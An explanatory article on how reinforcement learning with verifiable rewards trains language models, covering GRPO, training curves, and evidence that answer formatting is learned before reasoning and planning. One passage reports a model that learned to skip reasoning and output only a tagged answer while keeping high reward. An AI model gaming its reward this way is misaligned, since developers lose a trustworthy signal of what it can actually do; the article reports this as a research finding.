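# Successive phases in reinforcement learning runs of language models with verifiable rewards

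## How a verifiable-reward run works and what counts as a phase

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Developers start from a base model, meaning the model as it stands before the run. They have it write several solutions to each problem, then adjust its weights to make solutions like the correct ones more likely. Developers now use RLVR routinely late in training, after the model has learned from large amounts of text. Several studies report that models improve in a certain order during a run, with one kind of gain mostly finished before another gets going.

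The proposed order is format, then execution, then planning. The model first learns to put its answer where the checking program reads it, for instance between a pair of answer tags. It then becomes more reliable at routine work such as arithmetic and substitution. Later gains come mainly from better choices of strategy, visible in phrases like "let's try a different approach", a kind of language that drew attention in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This order combines two findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that formatting changed before reasoning improved. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that execution improved before planning, but it counted formatting as part of execution, so it gives no separate evidence for a format phase.

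### One training step

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At the start of each step, the current model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts, for each problem in a batch. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per problem, while *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 16. Sampling is random, so the rollouts for one problem differ, and the rest of the step depends on those differences.

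A program then checks each rollout. *DAPO* gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning. To make matching easy, Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks for 11 + 2 + 6, which is 19. Du and colleagues also required the answer to be inside an answer tag or a LaTeX box, so a correct answer anywhere else got no reward.

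The next quantity is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the push that each rollout gives to the model. GRPO gets it by comparing a rollout's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Scoring wrong answers −1 would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would change to match. Some papers don't divide by the standard deviation. Wang, Xu and colleagues, for example, write the advantage as reward minus group mean, which gives 0.75 and −0.25 for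 the same rollouts.

The division matters most when nearly all of a group's rollouts are correct or nearly all are wrong. For $n$ correct rollouts out of $G$, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$ for a wrong one. A single correct rollout in eight therefore gets 2.65, and a single wrong one gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or fails. When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step. Yu and colleagues saw the number of fully solved problems keep growing during training, and their system discards groups that are all right or all wrong and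 samples more until the batch is full. The problems that drive learning therefore change over a run, even if the training set stays the same.

Last, the algorithm updates the weights. It raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits the change. At the usual setting, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability in a successful rollout once it is 20 per cent above its value at sampling time. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, though *DAPO* drops that penalty.

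In the standard version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the answer tag, the long division and the phrase "but wait" are all pushed up or down together. Nothing in the algorithm puts format before planning. Differences between features appear only when the pushes from many rollouts are added up. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that the net push on any feature of the text has the same sign as the share of correct rollouts that contain it minus the share of wrong rollouts that do. Suppose that in the group of eight, both correct rollouts use the answer tag and so do three of the six wrong ones. The difference is 1 − 0.5, so tags become more common. If one correct rollout and three wrong ones contain "let's try a different approach", the difference is zero and the phrase gets no net push. The derivation leaves out clipping and the drift penalty, so it gives the direction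 of the change but not its speed. If features are learned in a particular order, the result suggests a possible reason, which is that some may separate right answers from wrong ones early in a run and others only later.

### Checkpoints and curves

A run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, but the same number of steps can mean very different amounts of training in different papers. One sampling step in *DAPO* covers 512 problems, 8,192 rollouts and 16 successive weight updates, whereas *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling.

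During a run, researchers save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights that they can test afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can time a change. Du and colleagues saved one every 50 steps up to step 600, which makes 13 with the base model. They tracked features, meaning recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, and found that about 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened by step 50. Because step 50 is the first checkpoint after the start, researchers can't tell from these checkpoints whether the features jumped in the first five steps or grew steadily over all fifty.

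The training software also records some quantities continuously, and most papers plot the same four curves:

- reward, the average score of the rollouts on the training problems
- accuracy, usually on separate problems that the model doesn't train on
- response length, in tokens
- entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty

Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. Measured accuracy also depends on the grader. Strict accuracy counts a response only if it is correct and in the required format, while lenient accuracy accepts a correct answer in any format. If strict accuracy rises while lenient accuracy stays flat, the model is mostly learning to format answers it could already reach. Response length tends to grow over a run, but Yu and colleagues report considerable stretches in which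 it stalled or fell. They also monitor entropy because very low values mean the model has stopped trying alternatives and very high values often come with gibberish.

### Token entropy, perplexity and pass@k

Token entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$. For example, the entropy is 0.69 if the model gives "so" and "but" probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

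Perplexity measures how unlikely the tokens that actually appear in a text were under the model's predictions. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of those tokens. If the model gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues compute both measures separately for planning tokens, which they identify with a list of recurring phrases called Strategic Grams, and for execution tokens, which are all the others. They also divide perplexity by its value at the start of the run, so a fall from 4 to 3 gives a relative perplexity of 0.75.

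Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each sample has an independent one-in-four chance, pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. Averages over many problems rise more slowly with k than this formula suggests, because some problems are harder than others. Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school word problems that a small mathematics model got right after reinforcement learning but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely next token. The base model's pass@1 on these problems was 0.235. If all 29 had been equally hard, its pass@8 would have been about 0.88, but the measured value was 0.78. It solved every problem within 64 samples. Researchers use pass@k at large k to judge whether a run added an ability or made an existing one dependable, though their conclusion holds only for the number of samples they drew.

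### What would count as a phase

A phase is a stretch of a run in which one kind of change accounts for most of the improvement. Phases may overlap, as Wang, Xu and colleagues describe theirs doing. A bend in a curve isn't enough to identify a phase, because curves bend for many reasons. In Du and colleagues' run, accuracy rose and then flattened because the learning rate was shrinking on a preset schedule, which made the updates smaller. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for another 2,000 steps, strict accuracy began to climb again. Someone with only the original curve could have mistaken the effect of the schedule for a phase boundary.

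A real phase change should show up as a change in what improves. For example, strict accuracy might rise for a while before lenient accuracy does, or calculation mistakes might become rarer before badly chosen plans do. If everything improves together, quickly at first and then slowly, the improvement is one process with diminishing returns.

Several measures should also place the boundary at about the same step, because a difference that is obvious in one curve may not appear in another. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), two GRPO runs at the 8-billion-parameter scale had overlapping reward curves and the same final reward, but their entropy curves separated near step 20 and stayed apart. Measures can also agree when there is no boundary. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the lexical, logical and semantic diversity of a model's responses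 over 200 steps, and all three declined steadily.

The pattern must also recur with other models and other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome, so a sequence seen in one run may be an accident of that run. Abdulsalam and colleagues average their learning curves over three seeds, but this only partly solves the problem. If three runs switched abruptly at steps 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000, their average would look like a gradual ramp. Marking the boundary separately for each seed would be more informative.

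More formal methods for finding phases come from other kinds of training. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and Saphra (2023) trained models repeatedly with different seeds, recorded many metrics throughout, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as a series of moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical metric values. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied the same method to four orderings of the same pretraining data. The orderings shared the same set of states but differed in how long training stayed in each, and the paper cites earlier work that found consistent pretraining phases across seeds. This is roughly what we would expect to see if phases recur across runs. Fitting a single model to all four orderings at once weakens the evidence a little, because it makes shared states easier to find. A five-state model will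 also divide a run into states even if the run has no distinct phases.

Any claim that RLVR has phases must account for evidence that the underlying change is smooth. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted straight lines to models' weights and to the log-probabilities of individual tokens over the course of training. Across 13 settings with different models, algorithms and learning rates, the typical fit had an R² above 0.7, meaning the line explained more than 70 per cent of the variation. Words like "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, with no sign of an abrupt change late in training.

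This is evidence against abrupt changes inside the model, but weaker evidence against phases in the sense used here. One reason is that R² can be high even when a trend is clearly curved. A curve that levels off exponentially and completes two thirds of its change in the first third of the run still has an R² of about 0.88 against a straight line, so formatting could finish early and still fit a line fairly well. Another reason is that the token measurements come from a fixed set of solutions that the base model wrote before the run. They track the probability that the model assigns to those solutions as it trains, so a new strategy that appears only in later rollouts might barely affect them.

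## The early reward jump from learning the answer format

On one grade-school problem in Du and colleagues' study, the model reached the correct answer, 7, before any reinforcement learning, but got no credit because it didn't put the 7 between answer tags. After training it did essentially the same arithmetic, added the tags and got full credit. A model that often solves problems but rarely uses the required format can therefore gain a lot of reward without solving any new problems.

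The tag rate is the share of responses that use the required format, whether or not the answer is correct. Together with lenient accuracy, it roughly determines strict accuracy, which is what the reward tracks:

$$\text{strict accuracy} \approx \text{lenient accuracy} \times \text{tag rate}$$

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 40 per cent of the time and uses the format half the time should have a strict accuracy of about 20 per cent. Multiplying the two rates is exact only if right and wrong responses use the format equally often.

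It also suggests why format might come first. Before training, Du and colleagues' model had a tag rate of 0.092 and a lenient accuracy of 0.275. At those values, raising the tag rate by one percentage point adds about 0.28 points of strict accuracy. Raising lenient accuracy by one point adds only 0.09, because most of the extra correct answers would go uncounted. By the end of the main run, lenient accuracy had the larger effect, with one more point adding 0.53 points of strict accuracy, compared with 0.31 for tag rate.

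### How much of the gain was format

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model already trained for chat. They tested it before and after a 600-step run, and again after continuing from the plateau for 2,000 steps.

| Stage | Tag rate | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate × lenient | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, start | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Short run, end | 0.533 | 0.308 | 0.164 | 0.175 |
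| Long run, start | 0.108 | 0.300 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Long run, end | 0.983 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.408 |

The long run's starting values seem to describe the model before any reinforcement learning, since the tag rate of 0.108 is far below the short run's final rate. If so, the lower half of the table covers all of the training, not just the extra 2,000 steps.

Strict accuracy is roughly the tag rate multiplied by lenient accuracy, so the logarithms of their growth factors add up to roughly that of strict accuracy. In the short run, the tag rate grew 5.8-fold and lenient accuracy 1.12-fold. Their logarithms are 1.76 and 0.11, so format's share of the gain on a log scale is 94 per cent. In the long run, the tag rate grew 9.1-fold and lenient accuracy 1.36-fold, with logarithms of 2.21 and 0.31, so format's share is 88 per cent.

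When the gain is measured in percentage points, the shares due to formatting and to lenient accuracy depend on which improved first. In the long training run, if the model was already wrapping nearly every answer when lenient accuracy rose, that rise accounts for 29 per cent of the gain. If lenient accuracy rose first, it accounts for only 3 per cent.

The formula fits well after training but badly before it. For the model at the start of the short run, it predicts a strict accuracy of 0.025, half the measured value. The paper's confidence intervals imply a test set of about 120 problems, so the model used the format on 11 problems and got 6 of them right, compared with 27 of the other 109. The few answers it wrapped were unusually likely to be correct, perhaps because it mostly used the format on easy problems. The formula therefore overstates the growth in strict accuracy, predicting a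 6.5-fold rise when the measured rise was 3.5-fold. Using the measured rise instead hardly changes the share due to format. The increase in lenient accuracy accounts for 9 per cent of the measured rise, and changes in which answers the model wrapped account for the other 91 per cent.

With so few problems, the gains in lenient accuracy are hard to tell from noise. The number of correct answers rose from 33 to 37 in the short run, which is well within chance, and from 36 to 49 in the long run. If we treat the two tests in the long run as independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. It's plausible that longer training improved the model's reasoning, but this test doesn't establish it.

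The continuation gives a rough check on the proposed order. If it began with about the same tag rate and lenient accuracy as the model had at the end of the short run, format accounts for about 69 per cent of the later growth on a log scale, down from 94 per cent earlier. Format's share fell as predicted, but it was still the larger contributor long after the first few hundred steps.

### What changed inside the model

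Du and colleagues examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a paragraph break. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, the numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the next. Du and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on activity pooled from all 13 checkpoints, which let them follow the same feature through the whole run.

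Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest near the model's output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for connecting text and for the objects and units in a problem weakened. The 86 per cent of strengthening that came before step 50 was mostly in features that the paper classes as formatting, while features tied to reasoning changed later. That classification is debatable because the feature that strengthened most responds to arithmetic operators, which could belong to calculation as easily as to layout. The 86 per cent is therefore only a rough measure of how early the model learned formatting.

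A steering test gives better evidence that these features affect formatting. The researchers added the strengthened features to the activity of the model from before training while it wrote. At the best of four strengths, the tag rate rose from 0.092 to 0.600 and strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, both slightly above the trained model's values. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.275 to 0.333. Random directions didn't produce the same peak, and at the highest strength the model's output broke down. Picking the best of four strengths slightly overstates the result, and the paper's summary reports a recovery of around 80 per cent of the gain.

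Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model seemed to need for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a comparison set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than 0.01. Boosting the arithmetic features in the untrained model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34 from training. A constant boost was thus enough to produce the answer format but recovered little of the arithmetic gain, which supports treating the two as separate kinds of learning. The removal tests were conclusive only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, not for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models.

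Formatting also carried over to other problems more readily than accuracy did. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03. In another run, the model learned to skip the reasoning on its training problems and write just a tagged answer. Its responses to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, but it still wrote full solutions to new problems.

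### Getting the gain from the prompt

If a run mostly teaches the answer format, showing the model that format should produce a similar gain. Few-shot prompting does this by placing a few solved examples before the question, without changing the weights. In Du and colleagues' test, the examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.760, so the examples produced 97 per cent of that gain. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.614, so the examples produced only 36 per cent of the gain.

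This control only partly isolates the effect of the answer format, because the examples also show the model how to lay out a solution and when to stop. Adding them to the trained model's prompt also lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 0.614 to 0.450, so the 36 per cent may understate the gain that a better prompt could recover.

The choice of examples matters too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tried several with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model pretrained heavily on mathematics. Its MATH-500 accuracy was 36.0 per cent with no examples, 49.8 per cent with four standard ones, and 59.0 per cent with a single problem about wind pressure on a sail and the model's own solution to it.

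The wording around the question can have an even larger effect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question and tells the model how to respond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent over five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5 per cent with the Qwen developers' template, and 0.0 per cent with a template from DeepSeek-R1 that asks the model to put its reasoning and answer in tags.

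The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter version with each template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs ended at around 40 per cent, so the apparent size of the gain depended mainly on the starting point:

| Template | Average before training | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 style | 7.9 | 32 points |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2 | 16 points |
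| Question only | 33.1 | 7 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. The same model could therefore show a large early jump or hardly any, depending on a few lines of prompt. The template also affected which training questions worked well. With the DeepSeek-R1 template, performance plateaued at a lower level when the model trained on a narrow set of questions, but with the Qwen-Math template, easy grade-school problems gave the best result.

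### Rewarding format alone

Researchers can also test the role of format by rewarding it regardless of whether the answer is correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1,209 training problems, giving full reward whenever the checking program could find an answer. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0 to 65.0 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent when the reward required a correct answer. The gain from the format reward was 77 per cent of the gain from the correctness reward on that benchmark, and 61 per cent averaged over six benchmarks.

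The same researchers also trained on just the sail problem with the ordinary correctness reward, which brought the six-benchmark average to 35.0 per cent. When they cut the problem down to its last step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, the average was 30.0 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent from the format reward. So a correctness reward can teach little more than format if the training problem is too simple.

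Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, measured the timing more finely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a format-only run and a correctness run followed almost the same accuracy curve for about 15 steps, by which point the model had made about 85 per cent of its total improvement. The format-only run then levelled off and barely improved over the next hundred steps. They repeated the comparison on other models, averaging accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

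| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format reward's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

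The share varies a lot between model families, and the exact figures are noisy. One of the three benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves its score by 3.3 points.

Format rewards do much less for some chat-tuned models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident, and uses a format reward as a control. Across six chat-tuned models and five benchmarks, most gains from the format reward were small. No model gained more than 1.2 percentage points on GSM8K, though one gained 11.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

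One of the six was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which Du and colleagues also trained. Format reward raised its MATH-500 accuracy by one point, from 54.8 to 55.8 per cent, whereas the tag rate in Du and colleagues' short run rose almost sixfold. Since the starting model was the same, the difference must come from the prompt, the grader or some other part of the set-up.

A format reward can also affect whether responses contain the correct answer at all. To check for this in their run on the sail problem, Wang, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The share that did rose from 35.8 to 70.6 per cent in the first 60 steps, almost exactly in line with the official score, while the share with a boxed answer rose from 59.6 to 97.4 per cent. The next 1,800 steps added only about 4 points of accuracy.

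The likely explanation is that the model often failed to finish. Before training, about 40 per cent of its MATH-500 responses repeated themselves at the end, which can stop the model from giving a final answer. Format and correctness rewards both reward the model for finishing. Accuracy rose to 63.4 per cent even after 20 steps of training with only a term that encourages varied output and no reward for answers or format. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that this gain also came from fixing the format, but they didn't test it.

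The early jump can therefore have at least two sources. The model may learn to put an answer it already reached in the required format, or it may learn to reach a final answer at all. Lenient accuracy distinguishes between the two. It changed little in Du and colleagues' short run, but in the sail run, most of the early gain would have appeared as better answers on this measure.

### Later tests on finished models

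In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much format contributed to the scores of released models. Lyu gave multiple-choice questions on subjects other than mathematics to four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being a base model and its version after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average gain from base model to trained version was 22.5 points when the responses were scored with answer-reading programs copied from public code. It fell to 4.0 points when the same responses were scored with a program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, which means 82 per cent of the original gain was format. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77 per cent.

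The mechanism was the same as in Du and colleagues' grade-school example. Among responses with a readable answer, the share that put it in a box rose from 27 per cent for the base models to 58 per cent after training. Even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, improved formatting accounted for 79 per cent of the gain.

But Lyu also found cases with almost no format gain. On ordinary mathematics problems, 96 to 97 per cent of readable answers had a box both before and after training. A 32-billion-parameter pair, trained with a different recipe, showed almost no format gain on the multiple-choice questions either, because its base model already boxed its answers when asked and so had little left to learn about format.

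Small changes in wording can also affect the reasoning itself. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B-Base begin each response with the word "Alright". This recovered 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The opening word doesn't help a grading program find the answer, so the improvement presumably comes from steering the model towards a more successful way of solving the problem rather than from easier grading.

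### Paying for format separately

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A few studies of other tasks reward format separately from correct answers. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained chat-tuned Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles and questions that need several facts. The format reward levelled off quickly while the accuracy reward kept rising. This agrees with the proposed order, but the model could earn the format reward even when its answer was wrong, which makes that order more likely.

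Learning one answer format can make a model worse at another. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025, *Single Answer Is Not Enough*) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions with a short phrase. When they asked the trained model for a ranked list of possible answers, the list contained the right one 3.6 per cent of the time, down from 40.0 per cent before training.

A separate format reward can also hurt performance on the task. *MEM1* (2025) trained a model to answer two questions at a time by searching a database repeatedly and keeping a short running summary. With an added penalty for misusing the required tags, the model learned faster but ended up averaging only 0.466 correct answers out of two, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. Its responses were also shorter, and the researchers suspect that the penalty discouraged it from exploring better ways to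 reason. This is a single comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even without the penalty, the model in *MEM1* took far longer than 15 steps to learn the format, and learning it interfered with the model's strategy. During the first 50 steps, only about 55 per cent of its actions were valid. The share then rose, but around step 150 the model began to search much less while its reward kept increasing. The researchers think that each search was another chance to break the format, so the model did better by searching less and answering with less information. It started searching more again only after step 200, when nearly all the format errors were gone, and its reward then rose faster.

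## How planning tokens are separated from execution tokens

To check whether execution improves before planning does, researchers must tell the two apart in a solution's text. Wang, Xu and colleagues count a token as planning if it falls inside a phrase on their Strategic Grams list, and as execution otherwise. They describe three kinds of planning phrase: deduction ("we can use the fact that"), branching ("let's try a different approach") and backtracking ("but the problem mentions that").

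### Building the phrase list

The researchers sample many correct solutions from the model at different points in its training and extract sequences of three to five words. Most of these sequences have nothing to do with strategy, so the researchers then pick out the ones that do.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, separated planning tokens from execution tokens by frequency. The researchers converted each phrase into a vector representing its meaning, grouped similar phrases into clusters, and kept the 20 per cent of clusters that appeared in the largest share of solutions. Counting solutions instead of occurrences prevents one repetitive solution from dominating. But a stock phrase like "the final answer is" could easily pass this test without guiding the reasoning.

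In the current version, Gemini 2.5, a Google language model, classifies the phrases, and the researchers then read through rollouts and add any it missed. The published list has 249 entries.

The phrases come from the whole run, so the list includes some that the model may have picked up only late in training. If so, early responses would contain fewer listed phrases partly because of how the researchers built the list. The list omits phrases that appear only in wrong solutions, unless someone added them by hand.

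The labels also apply to wording, which doesn't always contain the strategy. In one solution that Wang and colleagues print, the model uses "Maybe I can" to introduce the substitution k = b + c and m = a + d. Those three words are on the list, so they count as planning, but the substitution, which is the actual idea, counts as execution.

### Semantic entropy and conditional entropy

Semantic entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its use of the listed phrases. If phrase $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of all the listed phrases in a set of responses, then

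$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_g q_g \ln q_g$$

Suppose a model uses only four phrases. If one makes up 70 per cent of the occurrences and the others 10 per cent each, the semantic entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms). If each makes up 25 per cent, it is 1.39 nats, the highest possible value for four phrases.

Other researchers often use "semantic entropy" to mean the diversity of meanings among a model's answers, but here two phrases with the same meaning count as different. The published list has separate entries for "the problem says" and "the problem states", so a model that alternated between them would score 0.69 nats even if it used only one strategy.

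Wang and colleagues also compute a conditional entropy, which measures how varied the steps after a given phrase are. They take the entropy of the steps that follow each phrase and average it, giving more weight to common phrases:

$$H_{\text{cond}} = \sum_g q_g\, H(\text{next step} \mid g)$$

In the 70/10/10/10 example, suppose two steps are equally likely after the common phrase, while each of the other phrases is always followed by one particular step. The conditional entropy is then 0.7 × 0.69, or about 0.49 nats. If semantic entropy rises while conditional entropy stays level, the model is using a wider mix of phrases but following each one with about the same variety of steps as before.

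### How token entropy can fall while semantic entropy rises

Token entropy measures uncertainty at one point in one response, whereas semantic entropy pools phrases from many situations, so the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a model meets four situations equally often: a dead end, a suspicious result, an ambiguous question and a finished answer that needs checking. Early in training, it picks among four phrases with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, whatever the situation. If we treat each phrase as a single choice, the model's uncertainty at each choice and its semantic entropy are both 0.94 nats. Later, it learns to use a different phrase in each situation 97 per cent of the time, and each of the other three 1 per cent of the time. Its uncertainty at each choice falls to 0.17 nats because it is more predictable in each situation, but its semantic entropy rises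 to 1.39 nats because it now uses all four phrases equally often overall.

Most tokens are execution tokens, so average token entropy can fall even when the entropy of planning tokens does not. If planning tokens make up 5 per cent of tokens and their entropy stays at 1.0, while execution entropy drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the average drops from 0.43 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers who look only at this average may wrongly conclude that a model has stopped exploring.

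### Do the phrases really mark planning?

The published list is broader than the procedure suggests. Nineteen of its entries are single words, including "but", "so", "now", "since" and "therefore". The extraction step collects only runs of three to five words, so these were presumably among the later additions. They matter because semantic entropy gives common phrases more weight, and words like "so" are probably far more common than "let's explore a different possibility". If a model that used "so" for 70 per cent of its listed phrases began dividing its use evenly among "so", "but", "now" and "since", semantic entropy would rise from 0.94 to 1.39 nats, as in the example above, though this could be only a change in style.

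Some of the paper's own examples don't fit the list well. Wang and colleagues give "so we add 5 to both sides" as a typical procedural step, but "so" is on the list and would count as planning. The phrase "let's try a different approach" isn't on the list, but "let's" is, so a literal match would label "let's" as planning and the rest as execution. The list also includes "rearrange the equation", which describes routine algebra.

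Both categories include formatting. A model that is only learning to box its answers could therefore become more confident on execution tokens without calculating any better. The planning list includes the heading marker "## step", so a change in layout could also affect the planning measures.

To test the list, Wang and colleagues removed a random 30 per cent of the phrases and repeated the analysis on two Qwen models. The semantic entropy curves kept the same shape, and the perplexity and token entropy curves changed only slightly. This shows that the results don't depend on a few particular entries, but not that the phrases mark planning, because a random 70 per cent of almost any long list would probably behave much like the whole list. A typical random cut would also leave about 13 of the 19 single words in the list.

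Removing all the single words would be a more useful test. Researchers could also compare the results with those from a list of equally common phrases unrelated to strategy, or ask people to label a sample of tokens in context.

### Longer responses can raise the measured entropy

Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low, because chance makes the counts more uneven than the model's actual probabilities. Suppose a model uses four phrases equally often, so its true semantic entropy is 1.39 nats. In a sample of ten occurrences, the counts might be 4, 3, 2 and 1, which gives 1.28 nats.

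The size of this bias follows from how much each measured share varies. With $N$ independent occurrences, the measured share of phrase $g$ has a variance of $q_g(1-q_g)/N$. Expanding the entropy formula around the true shares gives an average shortfall of about

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{2q_g}\cdot\frac{q_g(1-q_g)}{N} = \frac{K-1}{2N}$$

where $K$ is the number of phrases the model uses. Statisticians call the adjustment for this shortfall the Miller–Madow correction.

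For 250 phrases, about the length of the published list, the shortfall in measured semantic entropy is 0.125 nats with 1,000 occurrences and 0.012 with 10,000. If longer responses raised the number of occurrences from 1,000 to 10,000, measured entropy would rise by about 0.11 nats even if the model still used the phrases in the same proportions. This is small compared with the maximum of 5.52 nats for 250 phrases, but it could matter when researchers compare two similar curves. Phrases within a response also tend to depend on one another, which makes the effective sample smaller and the bias larger.

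The size of this bias in Wang and colleagues' curves depends on the number of occurrences behind each point, which their description of the measure doesn't include. If they pooled all the rollouts from a large training step, the bias would be negligible. For example, 8,192 rollouts with 20 listed phrases each would give about 164,000 occurrences and a shortfall of less than 0.001 nats. If they instead calculated entropy for each response and averaged the results, response length would matter a lot, because the entropy of a response with 20 listed phrases can't exceed ln 20, or 3.00 nats, while that of a response with 60 can reach 4.09.

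Conditional entropy can be used as a rough check on this bias because it divides the same data much more finely. If each of 250 phrases could be followed by 100 different steps, the estimate would be about 1.24 nats too low even with 10,000 phrase occurrences. A growing sample should therefore raise measured conditional entropy more than measured semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues report that conditional entropy stayed stable while semantic entropy rose. The bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, unless the steps after each phrase also became less varied.

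Response length can also change the mix of phrases. A longer response has more room for checking at the end, for example, which brings in phrases like "let's double-check". A larger sample wouldn't remove this effect, because the model really is using different phrases. Comparing responses of similar length from different points in training would help separate the effect of length from a change in strategy.

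### Planning tokens and uncertain tokens

Token entropy can also be used to look for decisions, without a phrase list. Most tokens in a solution have low entropy, meaning they are nearly certain given the preceding text. Researchers call the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because the solution could continue in several directions at those points.

Wang and colleagues compared their planning tokens with the 30 per cent of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in this group, but they made up less than half of it. They conclude that high entropy is a poor way to identify planning tokens, since a model can also be uncertain about wording or a calculation.

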